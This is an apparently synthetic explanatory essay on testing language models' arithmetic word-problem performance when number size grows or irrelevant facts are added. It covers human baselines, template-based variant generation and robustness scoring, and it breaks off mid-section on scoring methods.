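# Testing language models on number size and irrelevant context, two things that people largely ignore

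## Why a benchmark should vary what people ignore

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers usually test a model's mathematical ability by giving it word problems and counting the right answers. Some also alter the problems in ways that should not affect how anyone solves them, such as making the numbers longer or adding an irrelevant fact. Models have often done worse on the altered problems, and researchers disagree about what that means.

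A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. The model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits, so a long number usually takes up several. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought.

A benchmark is a set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers treat the score as evidence of some broader ability. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the best-known benchmark of word problems. It contains about 8,500 grade-school problems by human writers, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Most of the published samples use small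 numbers. In one, a farmer gets 68 gallons of milk in the morning and 82 in the evening, and in another, two people divide 100 dollars. A third has a man spending $27,000 on books for three schools, but every division in it gives a round number.

GSM8K was hard for language models in 2021. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model that solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best models now score above 95% and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it is so easy that it can't distinguish strong models from one another.

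### One problem in three versions

Here is a problem in the style of GSM8K, followed by two altered versions.

- Small numbers: A library has 46 books. It buys 27 more and then lends out 35. How many books remain in the library?
- Five-digit numbers: A library has 46,183 books. It buys 27,459 more and then lends out 35,726. How many books remain in the library?
- Small numbers with an irrelevant sentence: A library has 46 books. It buys 27 more, and nine of the new books have blue covers. It then lends out 35. How many books remain in the library?

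The answers are 38, 37,916 and 38. The original is the base question, and the altered versions are its variants. Number size and extra text are nuisance features, which are properties of a question that should not affect which method solves it. Digit count is the usual measure of number size. The remark about blue covers is a distractor, a statement inside the question that does not affect the answer.

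### The argument for varying them

Someone who sees that the library question calls for an addition and then a subtraction can apply that method to any numbers, because it doesn't depend on 46 or 27. People mostly do this, though they are slower and make more mistakes when the numbers are long.

This regularity lets an examiner learn a good deal from a short exam. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation of a concept is a function that marks each string of text relevant to the concept as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0), and exactly one interpretation is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set is a minimal set of items such that anyone whose interpretation is in *H* and who gets every item right must hold the correct interpretation. Keystone sets can be short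 because *H* is small and orderly. For example, a person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

Let *M* be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set remains a valid test for models if *M* equals *H*, though their proof only needs *M* to contain nothing outside *H*. The test may not be valid if *M* contains an interpretation that no person would hold, such as a way of adding that works only for numbers under a thousand. They found signs of such a mismatch in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example. The concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, so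 the result makes the general worry about mismatches credible but doesn't establish anything about how models handle digits.

People carry a method over from one set of numbers to another, so exam setters have had little reason to test whether they can. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They argue that a score on AIME questions would not predict performance on larger numbers. They advise benchmark authors to include items that test the known sensitivities of language models, since human exams would rarely contain such items.

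GSM8K did not come from an exam, but its creators deliberately avoided near-duplicates. They told the problem writers not to reuse settings or templates, computed similarity scores between problems to catch repeats, and argued that a test of unique problems is more informative. This is a sensible way to cover many situations, but it also means that few if any pairs of GSM8K questions differ only in their numbers. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a model misunderstood a situation or mishandled the numbers.

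A model may rely on features that the questions hold constant. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. If the test pictures keep the training layout, a rule based on position scores as well as one based on shape. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a shortcut in animals, in which rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze were smelling the paint.

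A language model may also have memorised the questions, since a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes scores as a mixture of memorised questions, generalisation within familiar material and reliance on surface patterns. It reports that models' sensitivity to rewording correlates with how far the benchmark had leaked into their training data.

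If models are sensitive to details that people ignore, a score from a narrow range of questions supports claims only about that range. If a model answers 95% of two-digit variants correctly and 60% of five-digit variants, it scores 95% on a benchmark of two-digit questions and 77.5% on an even mix. In general, if a fraction *w* of the questions have five digits and the rest have two, the score is 95 − 35*w* percent, so it depends on a choice that the benchmark's author may not have noticed making. Adding more two-digit questions doesn't show how the model does on five-digit questions. With 1,000 two-digit questions, the margin of sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, but the model's accuracy on five-digit questions is still 35 points lower.

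How much this matters depends on what someone claims from the score. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, which mostly have small numbers. They become doubtful when readers extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". It may also matter less to a reader who only wants to know which of two models is better. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a study that systematically reworded benchmark questions, concludes that benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overestimate their absolute performance. But that finding is about wording, and a ranking could still change with digit count if one model handled long numbers much better than another.

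### Keeping the answer and keeping the method

Adding the sentence about blue covers to the library question changes neither the answer nor the arithmetic. The solver only has to read one more sentence and recognize that it is irrelevant. A distractor is therefore an answer-preserving change, and so is surrounding context, which is unrelated text before or after the question.

Changing two-digit numbers to five-digit ones keeps the method the same but changes the answer and adds work. Each of the two operations in the library question now involves five columns of digits instead of two, so the total rises from four to ten. Suppose that wrong answers come only from slips in individual columns, and that slips are independent and equally likely in every column. A model that scores 95% on the two-digit version would then score 0.95 to the power 10/4, or about 88%, on the five-digit version. Accuracy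 would fall further with multiplication, because the schoolbook method needs 4 single-digit products for a pair of two-digit numbers and 25 for a pair of five-digit numbers. On the same assumptions, 95% would drop to about 73%. Any solver that makes occasional slips should therefore be expected to lose some accuracy on larger numbers. A fall to 60% on the library question would need a further explanation, perhaps that slips become more frequent as numbers grow.

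Discussions of robustness often fail to distinguish number size from irrelevant context. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists both new numbers and irrelevant details as changes that preserve the logic of a problem, and treats a drop in accuracy under either as a sign of unreliable reasoning. Elsewhere, it reports that models' basic arithmetic fails quickly as the numbers in a calculation grow, especially in multiplication. If so, a drop in accuracy on variants with long numbers could come from the arithmetic alone.

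Taking the calculation away from the model can reduce the ambiguity. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often chose the right operation and then miscalculated, so they trained the models to use a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have the benchmark ask for an expression, such as 46,183 + 27,459 − 35,726, and have the scoring program evaluate it. If a model still fails on long numbers under that rule, it has set up the sum incorrectly or miscopied the figures. Whether a benchmark should work this way depends on whether the claim being tested includes calculation. Someone who plans to use a model without a calculator also needs to know how well it does arithmetic.

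### Earlier tests of the same kind

Both sorts of change have precedents in work on older systems, most of which did a single job such as classifying the mood of a text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted ideas from software testing into a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one skill with a batch of simple cases. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known way. One invariance test added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines and checked whether a system still assigned the same mood. Five systems, three of them commercial, failed between 7.4% and 24.8% of the time.

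Adding the blue covers amounts to an invariance test. The five-digit library question is closer to a directional test, because the right answer changes to a new value that the tester can compute. A tester also has to score correctness, because a program that always printed 38 would pass a test of invariance alone.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests models on contrast sets, which are test questions with small edits that usually change the right answer. A model that relies on an incidental cue will give the old answer and be wrong. For example, a caption that is true of a picture of two dogs becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". Across ten datasets, models that were then at or near the best available scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited questions. The largest drop was on DROP, a test of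 reading and arithmetic, where the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues also answered at least 100 original questions from each of four datasets, along with an edited version of each question. Their scores were between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited versions. Researchers who know a dataset well are not typical readers, but a model's drop is hard to interpret without knowing how far people's scores drop on the same questions.

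### What a failure can show

If a model answers the base questions correctly but fails on variants that differ only in digit count, and does so too often for chance to explain, then its correctness depends on digit count. Whatever the cause, anyone who planned to rely on the base score for work with longer numbers has good reason to reconsider.

The same result cannot show by itself that the model does not reason. A person who forgets to carry a digit in 46,183 + 27,459 has still worked out that the problem calls for addition. Failures on distractors are harder to excuse this way, but the distractor itself may be flawed. If the extra sentence in the library problem had been "nine of the new books arrived damaged", a careful reader might have wondered whether to count them. A model can also depend on a surface feature and still abstract elsewhere. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues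 from experiments with invented languages that models do abstract on the basis of meaning. It also suggests that at least some established benchmarks may not properly measure what they are meant to, and cites the falls in accuracy on altered GSM8K problems as consistent with this.

Success on the variants does not confirm that a model has the right rule, because nobody can test every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues wrote that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal only that a model has the wrong rule. A model that gets the five-digit library question right may still fail with nine digits, or with a distractor that is harder to ignore than the colour of a cover.

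## Are people really unaffected by number size and irrelevant information?

Longer numbers and irrelevant facts slow people down and sometimes make them less accurate, and the size of the effect depends on the people and the conditions they work under. Researchers who make these changes to a question usually assume that people would do about equally well on both versions, which is only roughly true.

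### Number size

Adults are slower and make more mistakes on 8 + 7 than on 2 + 3. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect, and it also occurs in multiplication. Practice probably explains part of it, since small sums come up more often and people remember their answers better. People also work out some of the larger sums in steps, for example by turning 8 + 7 into 8 + 2 + 5, and each extra step takes time and can introduce a mistake.

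Longer numbers also strain memory when people have nothing to write on. Someone who adds 46,183 and 27,459 in their head has to remember ten digits and the part of the answer already found while working through five columns, three of which produce a carry. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 language models with published human data on 13 psychological tasks, one of which was to repeat a list of digits. Even in that task, which involved no addition, people repeated nine-digit lists correctly only about 33% of the time.

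A person with paper can write one number under the other, work on one column at a time and go back to check. People are therefore least affected by number size when they are competent at arithmetic, have paper and are in no hurry. A model that writes out a chain of thought works under roughly similar conditions, while a model that must answer immediately is closer to someone doing mental arithmetic.

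Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, recorded two different kinds of error: slips and choosing the wrong method. They used problems in the style of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, the number of people with a virus doubles every day, the whole city is infected after six days, and the solver must say how long it took to infect half the city. The intuitive answer is three days, but the right answer is five. In an altered version, the number triples every day and the question is about 1/27 of the city, so the right answer is three days. Another version changed all three numbers, and the last replaced two of them with letters.

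Across 50 such problems, people's accuracy did not fall significantly when the numbers changed. Calculation slips made up 82.1% of their errors, and they blamed these mostly on fatigue. Five language models, including GPT-4, averaged 86.8% on the original problems, 68.5% with two numbers changed, 53.1% with three changed and 20.9% with letters. More than 93% of the models' errors on the altered versions involved a wrong step, not just a miscalculation. These model results are out of date, since o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already showed no significant drop in 2024 when the numbers changed.

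The human errors are consistent with people carrying a method over from one set of numbers to another, but the sample was tiny. Five researchers from the authors' own laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems, giving only 50 answers for each version. With so few, even a fall from 90% to 80% would not be statistically significant. The new numbers also added a step, because the original problem requires going back one doubling, while the altered one requires noticing that 27 is 3 × 3 × 3 and going back three triplings. And the numbers hardly grew longer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of digit count.

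Ma and colleagues also made the opposite kind of change, as in a contrast set, by keeping the wording similar but changing the method needed to solve the problem. In one set, the virus spread by a fixed number of cases per day instead of doubling. The five models averaged 12.5% on these problems because they mostly still treated the growth as exponential. The human participants did better than on the originals, since linear growth is easier to work out. o1-preview had no advantage here, averaging 10% over three sets of problems with changed methods.

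### Irrelevant information

Children differ a good deal in how well they ignore irrelevant facts. Those who are poor at word problems tend to hold on to details that better solvers discard, and inattentive children are also easily misled. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a 1999 study of poor problem solvers by Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto when they argue that problems with irrelevant information demand more advanced cognitive functions. A test that assumes people normally ignore distractors is therefore describing only capable solvers.

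Irrelevant information often slows adults down rather than making them less accurate. The standard demonstration is the flanker task, in which participants respond to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. For example, they might press one key if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. The row XXCXX is easy because every letter is assigned to the same key. In a conflicting row such as XXBXX, the outer letters are assigned to the wrong key, and people take longer to respond. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) puts typical human accuracy on conflicting rows at 93% to 96% and notes that most of the human research analyses reaction time. The models in that study were nearly perfect on the easy rows but scored about 40% to 60% on the conflicting ones.

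Hou and colleagues found a smaller gap. Conflict raised the error rate by 5.9 percentage points in people and by 12.5 points in models, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The people also had to answer before a deadline, while the models had no time limit.

The gap was much wider on the Stroop task, in which a participant sees the name of a colour printed in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour. People read the word automatically, which interferes with naming the ink. In the data used by Hou and colleagues, people scored 97.6% when word and ink matched and 92.5% when they conflicted. Models, which received the ink colour as a written label, fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. They answered with the word instead of the ink colour on 37.6% of conflicting items, compared with 4.2% for people. All 54 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and 51 answered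 without writing out any working, so the figures may not apply to the strongest reasoning models.

In another Stroop study, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) showed models pictures of lists of colour words. The study was first released as a preprint, and the journal PNAS Nexus published the final version in 2026. When every word conflicted with the colour of its ink, GPT-4o's accuracy was 91% on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten and 15% on lists of 40, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives 1% for the longest lists, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both accounts describe a collapse. GPT-4o dates from 2024. In September 2025 the team also ran a smaller test of three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini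 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*.

The source of the human figures is less clear. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes tests of models only. TechRadar reports human accuracy of around 95% in tests of up to an hour, and Patel wrote on Bluesky (suketupatel.bsky.social, 2025) that people can maintain 97% for 1,500 words. Neither identifies the people who achieved these scores. Hou and colleagues list the study among direct human comparisons, but the press accounts describe no human participants, so the figures may well come from earlier research. If so, the people probably did not see the same lists under the same conditions as the models.

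Flanker and Stroop tasks also don't test whether people can work out what is irrelevant, which is part of what makes a word problem hard. Participants know exactly what to ignore, so the only difficulty is ignoring it. Someone who reads in a word problem that nine of the library's new books have blue covers must first work out that the colour doesn't matter. High accuracy on a flanker task therefore shows that adults can ignore something they know to be irrelevant, but they might still misjudge what is relevant.

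### People and models on the same questions

A few studies have given people and models the same material. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did so to check an assumption in earlier work by two of the team. Those two had found that models did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones, and took this as a reason to doubt that models use instructions as people do. That inference holds only if people would do badly with irrelevant instructions.

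Participants judged whether one sentence followed from another. In the irrelevant condition, a remark about something else, such as how long to boil bonito flakes for stock, replaced the instruction. Each participant saw one test item, so that nobody could learn the task from earlier ones, and then four control items. The researchers collected 597 responses from American crowd workers, paid them 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer, and excluded 93 participants who had finished implausibly fast.

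People reliably ignored the irrelevant remarks and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With one such remark, a complaint about inflections in English grammar, people scored 79%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. When a misleading instruction instead asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but the models of the time often still judged whether one sentence followed from the other. GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern.

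So the researchers had underestimated people. But Webson and colleagues chose easy, unambiguous sentence pairs, and the irrelevant text replaced an instruction instead of adding a fact to a complete question. We therefore can't infer from this result how many people an extra number in a word problem would mislead.

In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) addressed that question more directly. They wrote five versions each of 25 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. One original problem asks how many ways there are to divide nine pearls among three girls. The version with irrelevant information adds that the girls are free divers who can hold their breath for eight to ten minutes. The version with larger numbers has 54 pearls and 13 girls. The other two versions retell the problem as a story or put it in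 formal mathematical language.

The participants were 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18, all with experience of mathematical competitions. Someone who has already solved a problem will find a second version easier, so the researchers used a Latin square to give each student only one version of each problem. They split the students into five groups of seven and gave every group all 25 problems, with a different version of each problem for each group. Each student saw each kind of version five times. The published comparison uses only the five best students in each group, which leaves 125 answers for each kind of version.

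| Version | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 78% | 82% |
| Irrelevant information added | 64% | 77% |
| Larger numbers | 70% | 67% |
| Retold as a story | 74% | 70% |
| Formal mathematical language | 63% | 94% |

According to the abstract, the changes significantly affected the model but did not affect human performance. The scores don't support such a clear contrast. Students scored 14 points lower when irrelevant information was added, while GPT-4 scored only 5 points lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. None of GPT-4's scores on the altered versions differed significantly from its score on the original wording. Its only significant differences were between its unusually high score on formal language and its scores on other altered versions.

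A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The students' scores fell by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 11 if we treat the 125 answers per version as independent. The true margin is wider because several students answered each problem, so the answers are not independent. The irrelevant facts may have made little difference to these students or a large one.

The students scored eight points lower with the larger numbers, but this was not mainly a test of arithmetic, because the markers accepted a formula as an answer. For 54 pearls and 13 girls, a student could write the answer as the number of ways of choosing 12 things from 66, without calculating it. However, the larger numbers made it impractical to list the possibilities by hand, which a student might manage with small ones, so they may have changed the practical method as well as the size of the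 answer.

People did much better than GPT-4 on one of the stories. A knight takes one of three roads to a town where he can choose among seven horses, and then one of five roads to a second town. All five students who were asked how many ways he could travel answered 15. GPT-4 got it wrong in all five attempts because it also multiplied by the number of horses, which gave 105. The students' agreement suggests that the intended reading was clear to them, though a reader might argue that riding a different horse is a different way to travel.

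### What a fair human reference requires

Some datasets that add irrelevant facts to school word problems have no human reference, which is a measurement of how people perform on the same variants under stated conditions. Yang and colleagues used a language model to add distractors to GSM8K problems and found that the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, fell from 62% to about 40%. They took the fall as a sign that their distractors were realistic and cognitively demanding, but they tested no people. A well-known experiment that placed facts about cats beside maths problems also had no human control group.

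Human answers would also help find faulty variants. Yang and colleagues' system produced a distractor in which a girl's grandparents gave her an extra two dollars, which reduced the amount she still needed to buy a wallet from five dollars to three. A second model caught the mistake. If such a check failed, the designer would still have reason to suspect the problem when careful people all gave the same "wrong" answer.

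The participants should come from the group the claim is about. A test of five researchers or of competition students can show how some skilled adults or such students perform. To claim that a model is less robust than ordinary adults, researchers should test ordinary adults and keep the lowest scorers in the sample. Researchers who compare a model with schoolchildren should expect the children to have more trouble with distractors than adults do, especially the weaker solvers.

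People and models should also be tested under similar conditions. If the model can write out its working, people should have paper and enough time to use it. If people can't use a calculator, the model shouldn't be able to run code. Patel told Dolan that models which write code tend to solve the Stroop task perfectly, but that this defeats the purpose of the test, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. But if the goal is to find out whether a system will get the right answer in practice, it may be best to allow the tools that people and models normally use. Pay and fatigue matter too, since a bored participant at the end of a long set can make mistakes unrelated to the variant.

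Researchers should compare the fall in people's accuracy with the fall in models' accuracy, because people and models may start from different levels. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 700 independent answers for each version, and more if several answers come from the same person or question. Ma and colleagues had 50 per version, and Nikolaiev and colleagues had 125.

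Researchers should also record what kind of mistake each solver makes and, for people, how long they take to answer. Two solvers can both lose five points of accuracy, one by carrying digits incorrectly and the other by counting the books with blue covers twice. A person may also take longer to answer without losing any accuracy.

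## How matched versions of a question are built and scored

A template is a question with variables in place of the names and numbers, plus rules for filling them in and computing the answer. Once a designer has written one, a program can produce thousands of variants with almost no further work. The hard part is writing rules that change only the nuisance feature.

### From one question to many

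As a template, the library question reads, "A library has *a* books. It buys *b* more and then lends out *c*. How many books remain in the library?" The program computes the answer as *a* + *b* − *c*. As a quick check, the program should give the original answer, 38, for the original values, 46, 27 and 35.

The designer then sets ranges and constraints. If the program draws each number from 10 to 99, a question may have the library lend out 80 books when it owns only 27. Requiring *a* + *b* to be at most 99 and *a* + *b* − *c* to be at least 10 prevents this. These limits also keep the running total and the answer at two digits, as in the original question, and still allow 173,880 variants. For five-digit variants, the designer can use the same rules with limits of 99,999 and 10,000.

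The ranges should include the original values, and typical values should be close to them. If the program picks evenly among the allowed combinations, the three numbers average about 40, compared with 36 in the original. A range of 10 to 999 would also include the original values, but about 91% of the numbers in it have three digits. A designer who used that range to test whether a model had memorised the original question would also be testing the model on longer numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found a shift towards larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K variants made from templates.

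Numbers of the same length can make a problem easier or harder. Adding 46,000 and 27,000 is easier than adding 46,183 and 27,459, which takes three carries. The program can count carries and final zeros, then either reject unsuitable numbers or record the counts for later analysis. It also has to avoid phrases such as "1 books" and, in problems with division, answers such as 7.4 children.

The designer adds a distractor by inserting "and nine of the new books have blue covers" after the purchase. The rules above guarantee that the library buys at least ten books, so the statement is always possible. Using "nine" in every variant keeps the distractor constant, but a small number may be easier to dismiss when all the others have five digits. A five-digit distractor would stand out less, but it would add another long number to read. Either choice is reasonable if the designer reports it.

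*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, as surrounding context so that the added text has as little meaning as possible. The paper leaves out strings that are common in English. Random web pages are closer to the text models are given in practice, but a page may happen to contain something that helps with the question.

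Finally, people should solve a sample of variants from every template to catch faulty distractors and numbers that make the story absurd. A number that is plausible for the books in a library, such as 46,183, is absurd for the pupils in a classroom. An absurd story may cause a model to make errors unrelated to the arithmetic, and the variants would then no longer isolate the effect of digit count.

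### Comparing like with like

Adding a distractor also makes a question longer, and length alone can affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which irrelevant filler text, and even blank space, lowered models' accuracy. A designer can control for length with a neutral version, such as "It buys 27 more, and the reading room looks out over the river." The added clause has nine words, like the one about blue covers, but contains no number that a solver might use. If accuracy falls equally in both versions, the extra number probably didn't cause the drop.

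The two clauses should have the same number of tokens as well as words. Models divide text into tokens differently, so clauses that match exactly for one model may differ slightly for another. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured the contexts with one model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so that all the models in those experiments received the same text. For models they ran on their own computers, they used each model's own tokenizer.

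A designer who varies both number size and distractors should test all four combinations. Here are invented results for such a two-by-two design:

| | No distractor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers | 90% | 75% |
| Five-digit numbers | 75% | 50% |

The distractor lowers accuracy by 15 points when the numbers are short and 25 when they are long. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other. Two separate experiments, one on long numbers and one on distractors, would not have measured the 50% in the bottom right corner, and adding their effects would have predicted 60%. Replacing the "no distractor" column with the neutral version, or adding a third column for it, also controls for question length.

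### The Alice in Wonderland puzzle

Test writers can avoid the extra calculation that long numbers require by using only small ones. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. No number in the puzzle is greater than seven, so every version is about equally easy to calculate.

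| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The researchers tested every model on every version at least 30 times under each of three sets of instructions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. GPT-4o averaged 65% across versions and instructions, Claude 3 Opus averaged 43%, and most of the other models averaged below 20%.

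Nezhurina and colleagues kept the story and changed the final question to find out whether the models had trouble with the family relationships or the arithmetic. One control asked how many girls there were in total. This also requires adding one to the number of sisters, and the researchers chose numbers that again gave the answers 7, 3, 5 and 2. Most models answered correctly nearly every time, including some that had never solved the original puzzle. So the models could read the story and add one, but often failed to see that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

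Differences in scores between versions are harder to interpret. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the versions as differing only in their numbers, but versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. Order can't fully explain the differences, because each order had one good result and one bad one when the researchers added the redundant sentence "Alice is female". GPT-4o did well on versions 2 and 4 and much worse on 1 and 3. Four versions are too few to separate the effects of order and number. Using every pair of numbers from one to seven in both orders would give 98 versions. The researchers name the small number of versions as a key limitation.

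Another version of the question added 60 to each number, which gave Alice dozens of brothers and sisters. Most models' averages fell, though Llama 3 70B's rose. This version made the numbers longer and also made the family impossible, so it can't show which change mattered.

A published template may also lose its value as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the puzzle and solved three of the four versions every time, but did much worse on a similar puzzle about Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that its training had included puzzles of the first kind. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples made from the original template and got the same pattern. Changing only the numbers doesn't protect a published template, so a designer should keep some templates private.

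Later tests covered reasoning models up to early 2025. In a version of the puzzle about friends, DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly 100% on one set of numbers but 20% on another, while the scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. But on a harder puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o3-mini's scores ranged from above 90% to below 10%. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that distilled reasoning models, which learn from the written working of other models, also varied strongly on the friends puzzle. More recent models may do better.

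### SetLexSem

*SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) uses set operations instead of word problems. A model receives two sets of numbers or words and has to list, for example, everything in either set (the union) or everything in both (the intersection). The benchmark varies the operation, the number of members in each set, the length of the members and the wording of the prompt, and draws 50 pairs of sets for each combination. The main score is the variance of accuracy across combinations, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency.

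Akhbari and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, whose average accuracy ranged from 58.6% for Mistral Small to 85.1% for GPT-3.5. Across models, accuracy was 90.4% when each set had two members and 54.4% when each had 16. They treat set size as an incidental feature, but comparing sets of 16 takes more work than comparing sets of two. High variance on this benchmark therefore partly reflects differences in difficulty.

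Another of their experiments kept the amount of work constant. Claude Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 91.8% when each set contained words of one kind, such as mammals in one and vehicles in the other. After the researchers swapped half the members between the sets, it scored 71.9%. As a neutral comparison, it scored 81.1% on sets of random words from the same pool. In one failure, the model gave "appearance" as a shared member of two sets that had none. One set contained "appearance", and the other contained "appearing" and "turnout".

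Akhbari and colleagues also crossed digit count with set size for Claude Haiku, as in a two-by-two design:

| | One-digit numbers | Four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two members in each set | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Four members in each set | 93.5% | 63.5% |

Longer numbers lowered scores by 11 points with small sets and 30 points with larger ones. Digit count may not explain the whole drop, because the way the program picks numbers also changes the answers. Two random sets of four one-digit numbers share at least one member more than 90% of the time, but two sets of four-digit numbers almost never do. So the right answer to an intersection question is usually one or two numbers when the numbers are short, and almost always "nothing" when they are long.

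In the researchers' analysis of errors on intersections of sets of numbers, about 97% of the wrong answers listed members when the intersection was empty. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from these empty intersections rather than from reading longer numbers. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping the number of shared members the same across versions.

### Scores for a set of matched questions

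The simplest score is the average accuracy change, which is accuracy on the variants minus accuracy on the base questions. A model that scores 90% on the base questions and 84% on the variants has a change of −6 points. It estimates how many more mistakes to expect, but gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

A stricter score is the share of base questions that a model solves in every version. It shows how often a user could change the details without getting a wrong answer, but it depends heavily on the number of versions, so two results are comparable only if they use the same number. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving each version of a question, and its mistakes are independent. It will solve all ten versions of about 60% of the questions, but all 50 versions of only about 8%. The score of a person who made occasional slips at the same rate would fall in the same way.

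Nezhurina and colleagues propose a score, *R*, that combines average accuracy with how even accuracy is across versions. They divide each version's accuracy by the total over all versions, then use entropy to measure how evenly the resulting shares are spread, scaled so that perfect evenness gives 1. *R* is this number times the average accuracy. A model that is right half the time on each of four versions gets 0.5, while one that always solves two versions and never solves the others gets 0.25. *R* is convenient for ranking models, but a reader can't tell from it whether a low value comes from low or uneven accuracy.

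For digit count, a useful score is the change in log-odds per added digit. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% with two-digit numbers to 60% with five-digit numbers. The odds fall from 19 to 1.5, and the log-odds from 2.94 to 0.41. Over three added digits, that is a fall of about 0.85 per digit, so each added digit multiplies the odds by about 0.43.

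This score assumes that every added digit changes the log-odds by the same amount. In the example, accuracy would then be about 89% with three digits and 78% with four. If the model instead stays at 95% up to four digits and then drops sharply, a single slope is misleading, so the designer should test the lengths in between.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on whether results are measured in percentage points or log-odds. In the invented two-by-two results above, the distractor cuts the odds from 9 to 3 with short numbers and from 3 to 1 with long ones. Both cuts divide the odds by three, so the ten-point interaction disappears on the log-odds scale. In the SetLexSem results, going from one digit to four divides the odds by about three with two-member sets and by about eight with four-member sets, so that interaction exists on both scales. Researchers should state which scale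 they use when they report an interaction.

### INS, WTD and the noise floor

Zhang and colleagues define two scores that keep gains and losses from cancelling out. Both start from Δ_i, the change in a model's accuracy on question *i* when irrelevant context is added. The researchers ask the question many times without context and many times with each of several contexts. Δ_i is the average accuracy across the contexts minus the accuracy without context.

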